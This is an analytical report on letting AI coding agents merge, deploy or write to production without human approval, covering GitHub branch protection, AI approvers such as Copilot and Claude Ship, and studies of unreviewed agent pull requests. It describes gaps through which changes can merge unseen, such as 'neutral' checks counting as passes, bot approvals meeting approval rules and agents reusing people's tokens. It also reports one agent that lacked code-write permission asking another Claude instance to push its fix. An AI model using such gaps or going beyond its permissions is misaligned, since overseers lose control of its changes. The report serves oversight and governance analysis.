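# Granting AI agents merge, deploy and production write rights without human review

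## How code reaches production, and where a person used to approve it

An AI coding agent is a program built on a language model that can read a codebase, edit its files and run commands, whereas earlier tools only suggested text to a programmer. Any organisation that uses one has to decide what the agent may do before a person reviews its work. Usually a person approves each change the agent proposes, but some organisations no longer require this for every change. They let agents add code to the main version of a product, release it to users, or alter live databases and servers without individual approval, and this report calls each such permission a grant.

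People often take the granting of these rights to mean that agents have moved from supervised to unsupervised work. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what the human approval did, so this section follows a change along its whole route to production.

### One small change, step by step

Suppose the checkout page of an online shop rejects postcodes that contain a space, and the fix is a single line. The shop keeps its code in a repository on GitHub, a widely used hosting platform. Its customers use production, the live system and its data, rather than the test copies. Whoever writes the fix, human or agent, starts by making a branch, a separate copy of the code where edits affect nobody else. At this stage only the author, or the person who set the task, has any reason to stop the change.

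The author then opens a pull request (called a merge request on GitLab), which proposes the change to the main version and holds it for checks. Opening it starts continuous integration, or CI, a set of automated builds and tests that run on every proposed change. A failed test can stop the fix only if the repository's administrators have made that test a requirement under branch protection, the rules that block a merge until set conditions are met. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check counts as met if its status is "successful", "skipped" or "neutral", and any person or integration with write access can set that status unless the administrators have tied the check to one particular app. Without that restriction, an agent with write access could report its own tests as passed.

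The next step is review. A colleague reads the changed lines and comments, asks for changes, or approves. Branch protection can require a set number of approvals, or approval from a code owner (the person or team responsible for the files), or from someone other than the last person to edit the request. Each of these people can hold up the postcode fix by doing nothing. Some products now let an AI system give the approval instead. Some organisations require approval as a written policy. The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* require at least one approval and forbid anyone to bypass the pull request. GitHub's default is less strict, because the restrictions do not apply to administrators until someone turns that setting on.

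Once the conditions hold, a person can merge the fix into the main version, or a setting called auto-merge can do it for them. At many companies, no person makes another decision about the fix after that. Amazon Web Services (2021) describes such a process in an article by its engineer Clare Liguori, attached to a filing with the US standards agency NIST. At Amazon, the merge starts the deployment pipeline, which puts merged code into the running system. The pipeline blocks any change that a team member has not reviewed, and Liguori calls that review the last manual approval before production.

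From there on, the checks that can stop a change are automated. The pipeline tests the change in several environments that imitate production, then releases it to "one box", which serves at most ten percent of a region's requests, and waits at least an hour. It then releases the change in increasingly large waves, taking four or five business days to reach every region. Throughout, the deployment system monitors an alarm tied to measures such as error rates and slow responses. If the alarm goes off, the system rolls back to the previous version, often before the engineer on call has responded. Liguori, writing in June 2020 about code that people wrote, says that nobody actively watches most deployments.

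Other firms keep a person at the deployment step. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, administrators can name up to six reviewers, one of whom must approve. They can also forbid people to approve deployments they started, impose a wait of up to 30 days, and let outside services such as Datadog, a monitoring product, approve automatically. By default, administrators can bypass these rules. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers are available only for public repositories, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. A small company with private code on one of those plans therefore has no such approval to remove.

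### Three rights, one of which avoids the pull request

An agent can hold three rights. The right to merge lets it merge a code change without a person's approval. The right to deploy lets it put merged code into production, also without a person's approval. The right to write directly to production lets it run commands that change live data or infrastructure, such as deleting rows from a database or shutting down a server.

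The rights to merge and to deploy often come together. In a pipeline like Amazon's, anyone who can merge can in effect deploy, because merging triggers a deployment. The two rights are separate only where someone has added a gate before production.

The third right, production write access, works differently because branch protection covers the repository, and the database is outside it. Access to the database depends on a credential, which is a key, token or account that lets its holder act on a system. The credential's scope sets which actions it permits. Someone with a broad enough credential for the shop's database could try to fix the postcode problem by rewriting every stored address. The command would go straight from their terminal to the live data, with no branch, no tests, no changed lines for a colleague to read and no entry in the repository's history. Rolling back the code would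 not restore the old addresses, so the shop would need a backup. An agent can gain this kind of access through someone's deliberate decision, or merely by running in a session where a developer has already logged in.

None of this is specific to AI. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), a talk by two Google engineers, describes a colleague who wants to delete some old data, writes a quick script that nobody reviews, gets a wildcard wrong and affects every machine. "We require peer reviews for code changes; why not production changes?" the speakers ask. They also calculate that if each engineer with dangerous access has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, the chance that at least one of *n* engineers will cause one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is under 1.4% for a team of 14 and over 75% for 1,400 people across a hundred services.

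Google's remedy was to require that every production change come from automation, pass a software check first, or go through an emergency route that leaves an audit trail. For riskier operations, it added an intermediary program that waits for a second person to approve. From a sample of incident reports, the engineers estimated that these measures would have prevented or lessened about 13% of the outages they counted as in scope. Google wanted software to make more of the production changes and people to make fewer, but it intended that software to perform only the actions its job required, at a limited rate. An AI agent with a broad credential looks much more like the engineer with the quick script than like that restricted software.

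### Why a grant might mean something

A company can lose money by removing human approval of its agents' code, whereas it risks none by announcing that it trusts them. If an agent's unreviewed fix breaks the checkout page, the shop loses sales and its engineers spend the evening on repairs. A company that accepts this risk presumably thinks its agents' errors are rare or inexpensive, so we seem to learn more from its decision than we would from a survey answer or a benchmark score.

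Regulators may also require someone other than the author to approve a change. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme on how organisations deliver software, describes this common requirement, known as segregation of duties, which is meant to stop any individual from controlling the process from end to end. If one agent writes the code and a second copy of the same model approves it, the firm will have to explain to its auditors why the second copy counts as a separate party.

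The inference depends, though, on the firm knowing how much harm errors do and bearing that harm itself. If an error leaks customers' data, the customers bear much of the harm. A start-up with eleven users has little to lose. A firm with excellent automatic rollback may grant merge rights because mistakes there last only minutes, in which case the grant is evidence about the rollback at least as much as about the agent.

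### Why it might not

Software was merging changes without human approval well before AI agents arrived. Most programs rely on dependencies, which are libraries that other people write and update. Dependabot, a bot that follows fixed rules and uses no language model, opens a pull request whenever a new version of a dependency appears. In *Automatic Dependabot merges*, a developer's blog post, Arko (2022) fondly recalls the days before GitHub bought the bot, when ticking one checkbox made it merge each update as soon as the tests passed. GitHub's *Goodbye Dependabot Preview, hello Dependabot!* (2021) gives a total of more than seven million merged pull requests from the older version of the bot, at over 30,000 organisations, but not how many of those a person had approved.

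According to *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022), GitHub left automatic merging out of its version of Dependabot because malicious dependencies could then spread without a maintainer's supervision. Users added the feature themselves with third-party tools, which auto-merged 8.17% of Dependabot's pull requests across the 1,823 projects the study examined. In total, developers merged over 70% of Dependabot's requests, with a median delay of four hours. Renovate, a competing bot, offers automatic merging as an ordinary setting. Dependabot users could still tell it to merge by leaving a comment, until GitHub (2026) retired that command in January in favour of the platform's general merge features.

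Not everyone accepted merging without human review. A University of Cambridge guide for its developers explains how to set Renovate to merge automatically, but notes that a human must still give approval. PRQL, an open-source project, stopped its bots from auto-merging in a change titled *ci: remove automerge job from pull-request-target*, after one pull request was merged before a maintainer could review it.

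The bots show that a merge without human approval is not, by itself, a sign of new trust in AI. It is less clear how far this precedent applies to agents. Dependabot's owner knows in advance that it will only edit version numbers, whereas an agent might rewrite the payment code. But the new version of a dependency can contain any code, which was GitHub's worry. Deployment has a similar history. "Push on Green", a Google article published in 2014 by USENIX, an association of computing professionals, already listed one kind of production release in which a person makes the final decision and another in which the test results determine it.

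A second objection is that many of the human approvals now disappearing were never worth much, because reviewers barely looked at the code. This is plausible but hard to document. *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, a guide by GitHub developer advocate Andrea Griffiths, says that readers have probably approved an agent's change without noticing, because the tests passed and the code looked clean. It also cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, for the finding that reviewers feel better about approving agent-written code even though it is more redundant. But the guide has no figures on how long reviewers look or what they miss. DORA's research found no evidence that formal approval from outside the team, such as by a change advisory board, is associated with fewer failed changes. However, DORA recommends review by a peer on the team, which is the approval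 that agents with merge rights bypass.

The third objection is that people may have moved from approving each change to supervising in other ways. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. Approving every change is one way to do that. Clinton, deputy head of security at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes another in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. The company sorts its code into risk tiers that determine how much human approval a change needs. It logs the reasoning behind each automated approval, and people review a sample weighted towards the riskier changes. Some codebases still require strict human approval for every change. This is Anthropic's account of its own practice, and it gives neither the size of the sample nor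 what reviewers have found in it. Errors found by sampling after the merge may also already be live, so the method works only where someone can still undo them. Chan and colleagues also stress that a firm able to exercise oversight can fail to do so, to save money or through neglect.

On balance, these objections largely refute the idea that a grant shows an absence of supervision. They do not affect the weaker claim that the firm has decided it can accept the errors it expects from a certain class of change, but that claim is interesting only if we know which class.

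### Five questions for any grant

A report that some company "lets AI ship code" could describe almost anything between a typo fix in the documentation and a free hand with the customer database. Five questions narrow it down:

1. Which right does the agent have: to merge, to deploy, or to write directly to production?
2. What share of changes does the grant cover, and in which risk tiers? Half of all changes may be less daring than 2% if the half is documentation and the 2% is billing.
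3. Did an agent write the change? An AI system that approves a person's code leaves one human who knows what the code does. An agent that merges its own may leave none.
4. Can someone undo the change, and how quickly?
5. Do people check a sample afterwards, and does anything happen when they find a mistake?

All five involve a difference between holding a right and using it. Amazon Web Services, in the same filing, advises government agencies to continually compare the privileges they have granted with those in use, and to remove the excess. The two can differ widely. For example, every administrator on a default GitHub repository can bypass branch protection, but many never will. Settings and permission lists therefore show what could happen, and Chan and colleagues name lists of AI systems' permissions among the easier things for a company to start tracking. Finding out what does happen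 requires counting actual changes. DORA suggests measuring the percentage that reach production without manual approval, broken down by risk.

A permission list can also understate what an agent can do. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigates incidents and has permission only to write documents, post in company channels and read production logs. It cannot change code. After a model upgrade, it used Slack to ask another Claude instance, which could write code, to push its fix. A human review gate caught the attempt.

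## Product features that let an AI approval count

In the autumn of 2026, GitHub and Anthropic began offering AI reviewers whose approval can count towards the approvals a GitHub repository requires. GitHub added the option to Copilot code review, its AI reviewer, on 1 September. Anthropic followed on 23 November with Claude Ship, a set of agents that review, repair and approve pull requests. GitHub's merge rules still apply to both products, so each repository's rules determine whether an AI approval counts and whether it is enough to allow a merge.

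### How a change can merge with no person acting

Suppose an agent wrote the postcode fix from the previous section. If the shop has no branch protection, it has no need of an AI approver, because any account with write access can merge. But suppose it requires one approval for every change. The fix can still reach the main version with no person acting on it if all of these conditions hold:

1. An agent opens the pull request.
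2. The branch rules require one approval, but not from a code owner.
3. The shop has let an AI system approve changes to the checkout files, and the system approves this one.
4. The required tests pass.
5. Auto-merge is on.

Anthropic's documentation describes this outcome for Claude Ship, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026). With auto-merge on and a suitable policy, a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person touching it. (If someone switches auto-merge on by hand for each request, that person has acted, though perhaps without reading anything.)

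GitHub can count a bot's approving review toward the required number of approvals, as Anthropic warns in its training material for engineering teams. A team may have required one approval when every possible reviewer was a colleague. Once an AI reviewer is added, the same rule no longer guarantees that a person has seen the code.

GitHub's setting that requires review from code owners prevents a change from being merged on AI approvals alone. An organisation names the owners of each path in a file called CODEOWNERS. If the payments team owns the checkout files and the setting is on, a change to those files can't be merged until someone on that team approves it, however many AI systems have approved. Anthropic recommends this setting to organisations that need separation of duties, and tells them to give every path an owner and name only people as owners.

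The advice about people matters because approval from any one matching owner is enough, according to the documentation of Charlie Labs, a vendor of coding agents. An agent with an ordinary account on the payments team could therefore give that approval. Some developers find it inconvenient that a bot outside the team cannot. Extra CODEOWNERS, an unfinished open-source project, offers a replacement check that would accept a bot's approval for any path the team's policy delegates to that bot. Its developers warn that it is not ready for production merges.

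The setting also needs support from other controls. A payments engineer might approve the one-line fix before the agent pushes forty more lines. Unless the repository dismisses approvals when new commits arrive, the approval will also cover those lines, which the engineer never saw. Accounts with bypass permission avoid the rules altogether. Honeydew, which makes a data tool that connects to GitHub, warns customers that if its app can bypass their rules, it will merge pull requests automatically and the approval requirement will never apply. Charlie Labs advises customers to protect people's credentials because GitHub cannot detect when an agent is using them. An agent with a payments engineer's token could therefore approve as that engineer.

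Neither auto-merge nor the merge queue can approve a change. A merge queue retests each change on top of the newest main version, which catches two changes that pass separately but fail together. But both features remove the person who used to press the merge button, and so remove a last chance for someone to look at the change.

### Copilot's approvals

Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. The assessment does not count towards any merge requirement, but an administrator can also allow Copilot to submit approvals that count towards the required number. This ability is off by default. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, and someone can then request another review.

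Administrators control the feature at three levels. For a whole enterprise, they can only keep approvals off or leave the choice to the organisations within it. An organisation's administrators can turn approvals on or off everywhere, enable them for chosen repositories, or let each repository decide. One organisation-wide setting could therefore turn approvals on for many teams that never asked for them. For a single repository, administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

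File paths are a crude measure of risk. A shop might keep its postcode check in the same file as its delivery charges. If an administrator lets Copilot approve changes to that file, Copilot could approve a one-line fix to the postcode check, but also a change that makes every delivery free. The shop could split the code into separate files, but it would then be organising its code to suit its approval rules.

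The assessments give a team an easy way to test Copilot. The team can leave approvals off for a few months, record where Copilot and its own reviewers disagree, and check later who was right. GitHub released the feature as a public preview on plans ranging from Copilot Pro, for individuals, to Copilot Enterprise. Many repositories therefore gained the option on the same day, but Copilot's approvals didn't count in any of them until an administrator turned approvals on.

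### What Anthropic changed between March and November

When Anthropic launched Code Review on 9 March 2026, it already described human review as a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer grew 200% in a year and that many pull requests get a skim instead of a close read. Even so, the company said the tool was meant to support human reviewers and would not approve pull requests automatically, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026).

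According to Anthropic's documentation, Code Review's findings neither approve nor block a change, and its check always ends as "neutral". GitHub counts "neutral" as a pass, so a change with a serious bug would still meet the requirement if a team made the check compulsory. To block the change, the team would have to write its own test that reads the number of findings and fails if there are any.

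Claude Ship keeps Code Review and adds two agents, both in beta. PR Steward repairs failed tests, resolves merge conflicts and responds to reviewers' comments. After each push it explains what it changed and how to undo it, but it cannot approve or merge. Claude Approvals applies a policy written by the team and can submit an approving review. That approval only satisfies a condition for merging; a person or GitHub's auto-merge still performs the merge. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two steps. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, for example, describes the service as deciding whether to merge.

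Anthropic justified the change mainly by the amount of code. In its announcement, which ITPro quotes, the company argued that a person can easily approve every change when people write every line, but that Claude now writes most of the code on its Claude Code team. This explains why Anthropic wants faster approval but not why approval has become safe to automate, since the company described the same bottleneck in March.

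As evidence of safety, the company cites that team's record from June to September, when the number of pull requests it merged more than doubled and the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal notes that nobody outside the company has checked these figures. Anthropic describes Claude's review as one layer of a broader process, so we cannot credit the improvement to AI approvals in particular.

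### The policy file

A team turns on Claude Approvals by adding a file named `.claude/approvals.yml` to its repository. Each rule in the file covers certain paths and sets how many people must approve changes to them and whether Claude may approve. Anthropic's product documentation, *Claude Approvals*, gives an example that requires two people for billing code and one person for test data once Code Review has passed. If several rules match, the strictest applies.

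Rules can also be more specific than a limit by file path. They can depend on the size of a change, who opened it, the branch it targets, or a classifier, which is a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. The shop could let Claude approve changes of under ten lines to the checkout page and require a person to approve anything longer. This resembles the risk tiers that Clinton described at Anthropic, but customers can write the rules themselves. The rules cannot use test results, so the tests have to remain a separate requirement in GitHub.

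Claude reads the policy from the repository's default branch, usually main, so an agent cannot loosen the rules in the same pull request that is up for approval. But once the initial setup is complete, anyone who can merge a policy file into that branch can turn Approvals on. The owner of the company's Claude account can turn the feature off everywhere. An administrator has to allow Copilot's approvals to count, whereas a developer with merge rights might allow Claude's in an ordinary pull request. A cautious team would also make a person the code owner of the policy file.

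Anthropic openly lists ways in which a change can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it:

- The Claude Approvals check blocks a merge only if the team has made it a required check in GitHub.
- The policy calls each required person a "seat", and the author can fill one. With one seat, nobody else has to look. With none, a change that a bot wrote can merge when no person has seen it.
- If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can be that approval.
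- A rule that lets Claude approve does not by itself start a Code Review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

Claude can approve a change without a Code Review. A team has to request the review separately, and it has a financial reason not to. In October, Anthropic put the average cost of a Code Review at $15 to $25. Claude Approvals has no base charge, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, but a policy that relies on Code Review triggers a paid review. At October's prices, a team merging a hundred small changes a day would save $1,500 to $2,500 daily by letting Claude approve them without a Code Review, and its repository would still show an approval on every change.

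The rule about seats has a similar weakness. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes the `/ship` command, which has Claude commit the pending changes, open a pull request in the developer's name, review the code and fix the findings it considers valid. Claude then watches the pull request for up to seven days and deals with failed tests and comments. The command will not commit changes to files that set rules, including anything in the folder that holds the approval policy, so a developer has to commit those by hand.

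GitHub names a person as the author of code that Claude may have written entirely. If the policy requires one person to be involved, that developer can meet the requirement, and Claude can give the approval that GitHub requires. The repository then shows a human author and a separate approver, as an auditor would want, even though the same model may have written and approved the code and the developer may have read none of it.

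### Trying it without letting it decide

Anthropic warns that Claude Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". It recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in observe-only mode, in which Claude reports what the policy would decide without approving anything. Later, a team can require the Claude Approvals check in its branch protection.

Trying the feature in observe-only mode can reduce how much review a team gets. ryanvale (2026), in *Claude Approvals 的 observe 模式，不等於零副作用*, a post on a Taiwanese site for developers, points out that even in this mode, adding a policy file usually stops automatic Code Reviews of any pull request whose files all fall under the policy, unless a matching rule names Code Review. The check also normally ends as "neutral" in this mode, which GitHub treats as passing. A team that installed the file only to observe could therefore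 get fewer reviews while still seeing passed checks. The post is one developer's reading of the documentation and includes no test of the product, but Anthropic's sample policy contains a line whose stated purpose is to keep automatic reviews running.

It is also unclear how much a team would learn from watching. The team could measure how often Claude's decision matches the human reviewer's, but if the reviewers were barely looking, close agreement would show only that Claude approves about as readily as they do. A better test would count the changes that Claude would have approved and that the team later reverted or traced to an incident. This takes longer, and a small team may have too few failures to draw a conclusion.

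### Smaller vendors, GitLab and deployment

The AI code reviewer cubic can also submit GitHub approvals for changes that it considers low-risk and free of problems, such as documentation or small configuration edits. The feature is off by default and has a shadow mode that never submits a real approval. Teams can limit approvals to listed paths, or name sensitive files, such as database migrations, that cubic must never approve.

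By default, a new installation of cubic also does not approve changes from outside contributors in public repositories. Bots that the team has enabled count as trusted authors, so cubic can approve an agent's change if it satisfies the team's other rules. This is a reasonable defence against malicious code from strangers, but it would be harder to justify as a judgement about who writes good code.

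Dash0, which sells monitoring software, announced a similar tool on 6 November in *AutoMerge approves your pull requests*. The tool uses AI evaluators to score each pull request and approves those that meet the team's rules. It starts in a dry run that only posts comments. All four products therefore require somebody to decide that the AI system's approval should count.

GitLab's merge request approval policies can require a person's approval based on security scan results, for example when a scan finds a new vulnerability. These policies use automation to add human review, whereas the AI approvers on GitHub can replace it.

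Copilot's approvals and Claude Ship extend only as far as merging, and both launched without the right to deploy code or write directly to production. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to developing software with agents, lists deployment among the stages that still run at human speed. This limit makes little difference in a pipeline like Amazon's, where merging triggers deployment.

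The launch dates show when it became easy to let an AI approval count, but not how many firms have done so. Some firms may have done it earlier with their own bots, since the features rely on GitHub counting a bot's approval. Early usage figures for Claude Ship could also overstate adoption. Anthropic is offering eligible enterprise customers at least $10,000 in credits, which expire 30 days after a customer claims them, so some of the first users will be trying it because it is free. Others will be using observe-only mode and will not have granted the AI any rights.

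### One evening's documentation fix

Anthropic says it uses Claude Ship on many of its own pull requests, and Help Net Security describes one of them. The documentation for Anthropic's Analytics API, which lets other programs request usage data, had confused a customer by implying that an Admin key, a kind of credential, could retrieve data for the Pro and Team plans. A product manager on the Claude Code team asked Claude Tag, another of the company's agents, whether a fix was already under way. Claude Tag opened a pull request to correct the documentation. Code Review found nothing serious enough to block it, a "documentation reviewer" signed off, the change passed Claude Approvals, and it merged that evening.

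The example is convincing on speed. A product manager's question led to a finished correction within hours, and no engineer had to stop other work to write it. The change also carried very little risk, because it altered an explanation and no running code, and Anthropic could have restored the old text in minutes. Most teams willing to let an AI system approve anything would probably start with changes like this.

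It is much less clear that an AI system's approval let the change through. Claude Approvals can submit its own approval or just confirm that the right people have approved, and "Passed Claude Approvals" could describe either case. It is also unclear who or what performed the merge, and whether the documentation reviewer was a person. If the reviewer was an agent, the only human involved may have been the product manager, who had only asked a question. If the reviewer was a person, then a human approved the change before it merged, even though Anthropic chose it as an example of AI approval.

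## What public repositories show about unreviewed agent changes

Anyone can see who commented on a pull request in a public GitHub repository, who approved it and whether it merged. Researchers have examined these records for tens of thousands of agent-authored pull requests, mostly from before Copilot or Claude could give an approval that counted. The reported share with no human review ranges from under 2% to about 87%, largely because each team used its own definition of review.

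### How researchers find agents' pull requests

Many of these studies use AIDev, a dataset that Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan built from public GitHub activity. It contains 932,791 agent-authored pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026), a study that samples from it. Five agents wrote them: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Most researchers use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 popular repositories, meaning those with roughly 100 or more stars from GitHub users.

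AIDev's builders identified agents by their accounts or by a signature. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, which makes them easy to identify. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them, so they can be identified only by a signature, such as a line in the description that credits the agent. If a developer deletes that line, the pull request is left out of AIDev and may be included in a sample of human work.

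The curated pull requests in AIDev date from 24 December 2024 to 30 July 2025, so they record how people treated the agents of that time. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a GitHub figure from June 2026 of more than 17 million agent pull requests a month. At that rate, agents open more pull requests in two days than the whole of AIDev contains. Agents are also unevenly represented in the curated part. *VeeReview* notes that a 10% sample of it would include only 46 pull requests from Claude Code, which implies about 460 in all, too few to say much about that agent.

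### Where the 84% comes from

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines who reviewed each of the 33,596 pull requests. It found no recorded review on 20,621 and AI-only review on 7,625, so 28,246 (84%) had no recorded human review. People reviewed the remaining 5,350, usually alongside an AI reviewer.

On its own, this figure suggests that popular projects wave agents' code through. But Duma and colleagues also looked at the repositories for which they had both agent-authored and human-authored pull requests, and there the difference almost vanishes:

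| Pull requests | Total | No recorded review | AI-only review | No recorded human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By agents, all popular repositories | 33,596 | 20,621 | 7,625 | 28,246 (84.1%) |
| By agents, repositories with both kinds | 9,616 | 2,781 | 3,939 | 6,720 (69.9%) |
| By people, the same repositories | 5,574 | 1,924 | 1,932 | 3,856 (69.2%) |

In these repositories, about seven in ten pull requests had no recorded human review, whether an agent or a person wrote them. The other repositories must therefore raise the overall agent figure to 84%. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves 23,980 agent pull requests in those other repositories, of which 21,526 (90%) had no recorded human review. We have no human baseline for that group.

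Many of those repositories probably have few people available to review changes. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) covers 25,264 of the curated pull requests, from 2,361 repositories. Only 343 of the repositories had five contributors or fewer, but these averaged 50.2 agent pull requests each, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). That works out at about 17,200 pull requests, or 68% of the total. A few very active projects raise the average, so a small number of people who use agents heavily could account for much of the headline figure.

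Despite the near-equality, agents' code may get less human attention than people's code. An unreviewed change by a colleague still has one person who understands it, whereas an agent's may have none. Among reviewed pull requests in the shared repositories, people alone had reviewed 25% of those written by humans but only 8% of those written by agents. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI system, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of their comments on people's work. Duma and colleagues count these instructions as human participation, along with comments that say only "thanks".

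The human sample is also imperfect. Duma and colleagues had to remove 1,044 supposedly human pull requests that bots or agents had created. *VeeReview* did not consider AIDev's human data comparable, so it collected its own. It found no eligible human-authored match in the same repository for 2,194 of the 3,760 sampled agent pull requests.

The 84% is limited evidence about grants for two further reasons. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they could not distinguish a silent approval from no review. If a colleague reads the postcode fix and clicks "approve" without commenting, the pull request has the approval that branch protection requires but is still counted in the 84%. The count also includes pull requests that were never merged, and when a maintainer closes an agent's request unread, nobody is exposed to its code.

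### Merged changes, and whose name is on them

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) avoid the last problem in *On Autopilot?* by separating merged pull requests from rejected ones. They also collected a much larger baseline of 174,567 human-only pull requests from the same repositories and period. They counted a pull request as having no human feedback if only AI bots and its creator had commented on or reviewed it.

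By that measure, 19.8% of merged human-only pull requests had no human feedback, compared with 79.0% (15,219 of 19,263) of merged pull requests that developers had opened from their own accounts with an agent's help. The 79.0% covers all contributors. The share was about 60% among those who owned some of the project's existing code and 87% (11,817 of 13,618) among those who owned none. The 87% comes from the paper's table, but its abstract gives approximately 80% for the same group.

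Surprisingly, only 83 (under 2%) of the 4,751 merged pull requests that agents had opened from their own bot accounts had no human feedback. It is hard to believe that projects supervise Copilot and Devin almost perfectly while ignoring what Codex does.

A simpler explanation is whose account opens the pull request. Suppose a developer asks Copilot for the postcode fix. Copilot opens a pull request under its own account, the developer comments that the fix should handle tabs as well, Copilot adds that, and the developer merges. Gao and colleagues would record human feedback. If the developer asks Codex instead and everything else happens the same way, the pull request carries the developer's name. Gao and colleagues don't count comments by a pull request's creator, so they would record no human feedback for the same supervision.

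The account name may not explain the whole gap. LogicStar, a company that tracks agents' pull requests, notes that Codex creates a pull request only after a person approves it, while Copilot opens drafts without asking. A Codex user may therefore have read the change before there was a pull request to comment on.

Among contributors without prior ownership, merged pull requests made with an agent took 0.18 days on average, a little over four hours, compared with 3.7 days for those made without one. This does not necessarily mean that projects accept strangers' AI-written code with little review. Gao and colleagues suggest that the tasks may have been easy, and some of these contributors may not be strangers. The researchers assigned ownership by who had last edited each line just before the project's first agent pull request, and they did not link different usernames belonging to one person.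 A maintainer who commits under a second name would count as owning nothing, and so might a new colleague with full merge rights.

### One developer, or nobody

Raida and Hou used much of the same data as Duma and colleagues but reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In 78.9% of their pull requests, one developer both reviewed and edited the agent's work. The share rises to nearly nine in ten when it includes pull requests that one developer reviewed without editing.

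The two studies can hardly both be right if "review" means the same thing in each, but Raida and Hou identified human participants from several kinds of record, including who merged or closed the request. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that only 24.2% of the curated pull requests received a formal review, so most of these lone reviewers must have left some other trace, most likely the merge itself. Someone who merges an agent's request without commenting can therefore count as oversight in one study and as missing oversight in the other, and it is impossible to tell from either study whether that person read the code.

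Raida told Help Net Security that pull requests merged at nearly the same rate with a single reviewer (81.2%) as with several people involved (80.3%). This is weak evidence against a second reviewer, because the two groups contained different kinds of work (new features were the most common type for one person, fixes for several) and the data don't cover later reverts or bugs.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, a study of public repositories, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the person who launched the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests. The comparable share for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agent changes get more independent review than human changes if the launcher counts as a reviewer, but less if the launcher counts as the author.

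Like Agarwal and colleagues, I would not settle by definition whether a developer who requested a change can also count as its reviewer. In the shop example, a developer who asks for a postcode fix and reads all of it has supervised the agent, probably well. But the developer also wanted the fix, chose how to describe it and has a reason to finish quickly, so an auditor who requires a separate reviewer would want someone else to check it.

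Agarwal and colleagues found that more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the human baseline of about 14%. They interpret this as an initial willingness to merge agents' output unchecked, followed by a return to ordinary habits. Their series is the longest of its kind among the studies here, and it runs counter to the idea that people are steadily reviewing less. However, they warn that their trends can reverse under equally defensible choices, and they cite work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

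Reading pull requests by hand provides limited evidence. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started with 11,048 closed agent pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars. They removed 1,249 that only bots had reviewed and called the remaining 9,799 human-reviewed. That label seems too broad, because Duma and colleagues found no recorded review of any kind on most agent pull requests in a similar set. The 9,799 therefore probably include many that nobody had commented on.

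Peralta and colleagues inspected a sample of 364 merged pull requests by AI agents. In 288 of them (79.1%), reviewers neither prompted a revision nor added code. In 28, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 a person changed the code directly. The remaining 20 left too little evidence to classify. Copilot and Devin, the two agents with bot accounts, accounted for 54 of the 56 cases in which people visibly intervened. Codex accounted for one, out of its 167 pull requests in the sample.

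That fits the account-name explanation, but it also fits if Codex users make their corrections before the pull request is opened. We would also expect a careful reviewer who found nothing wrong to merge without feedback, and the shop's one-line fix may have been right.

### AI reviewers on agents' work

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public events from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for pull requests that AI had both written and reviewed. They identified 2,830,284 agent-authored pull requests, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of these, most often Copilot. A different product reviewed 45,269, and some pull requests had both kinds of review.

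The practice grew from fewer than 100 such pull requests in the first quarter of 2025 to around 80,000 in the third. The AI reviews often arrive before a person would have opened the page. Where the timestamps were complete, the median wait for a first AI review was 1.2 minutes when a different product from the one that wrote the change reviewed it, and 4.7 minutes when the same product did.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb collected only AI reviews and could not see whether a person had reviewed the same change, so the 8.8% does not measure AI-only review. That figure also depends on strict rules for recognising agents. They set aside 38% of their 4.56 million candidates, nearly all because the only evidence of an agent was the branch name, which any user can choose.

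AI reviewers seem to be much more common in popular projects, though the two studies compared here cover different periods and use different rules. In Duma and colleagues' data, an AI system had reviewed 11,659 of the 33,596 agent pull requests (35%). Few of these reviews could have done what Claude Approvals does, because both datasets end before Copilot's approvals could count.

### A tracker that rose by ten points

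The newest figures come from Amplifying, which publishes an index of coding agents' public output. According to its *Autonomy* (2026), 44.3% of merged agent pull requests from 7 May to 5 June 2026 had no human reviewer, based on a sample of 230. Amplifying's figure for 16 July to 14 August is 54.5%, based on a sample of 268.

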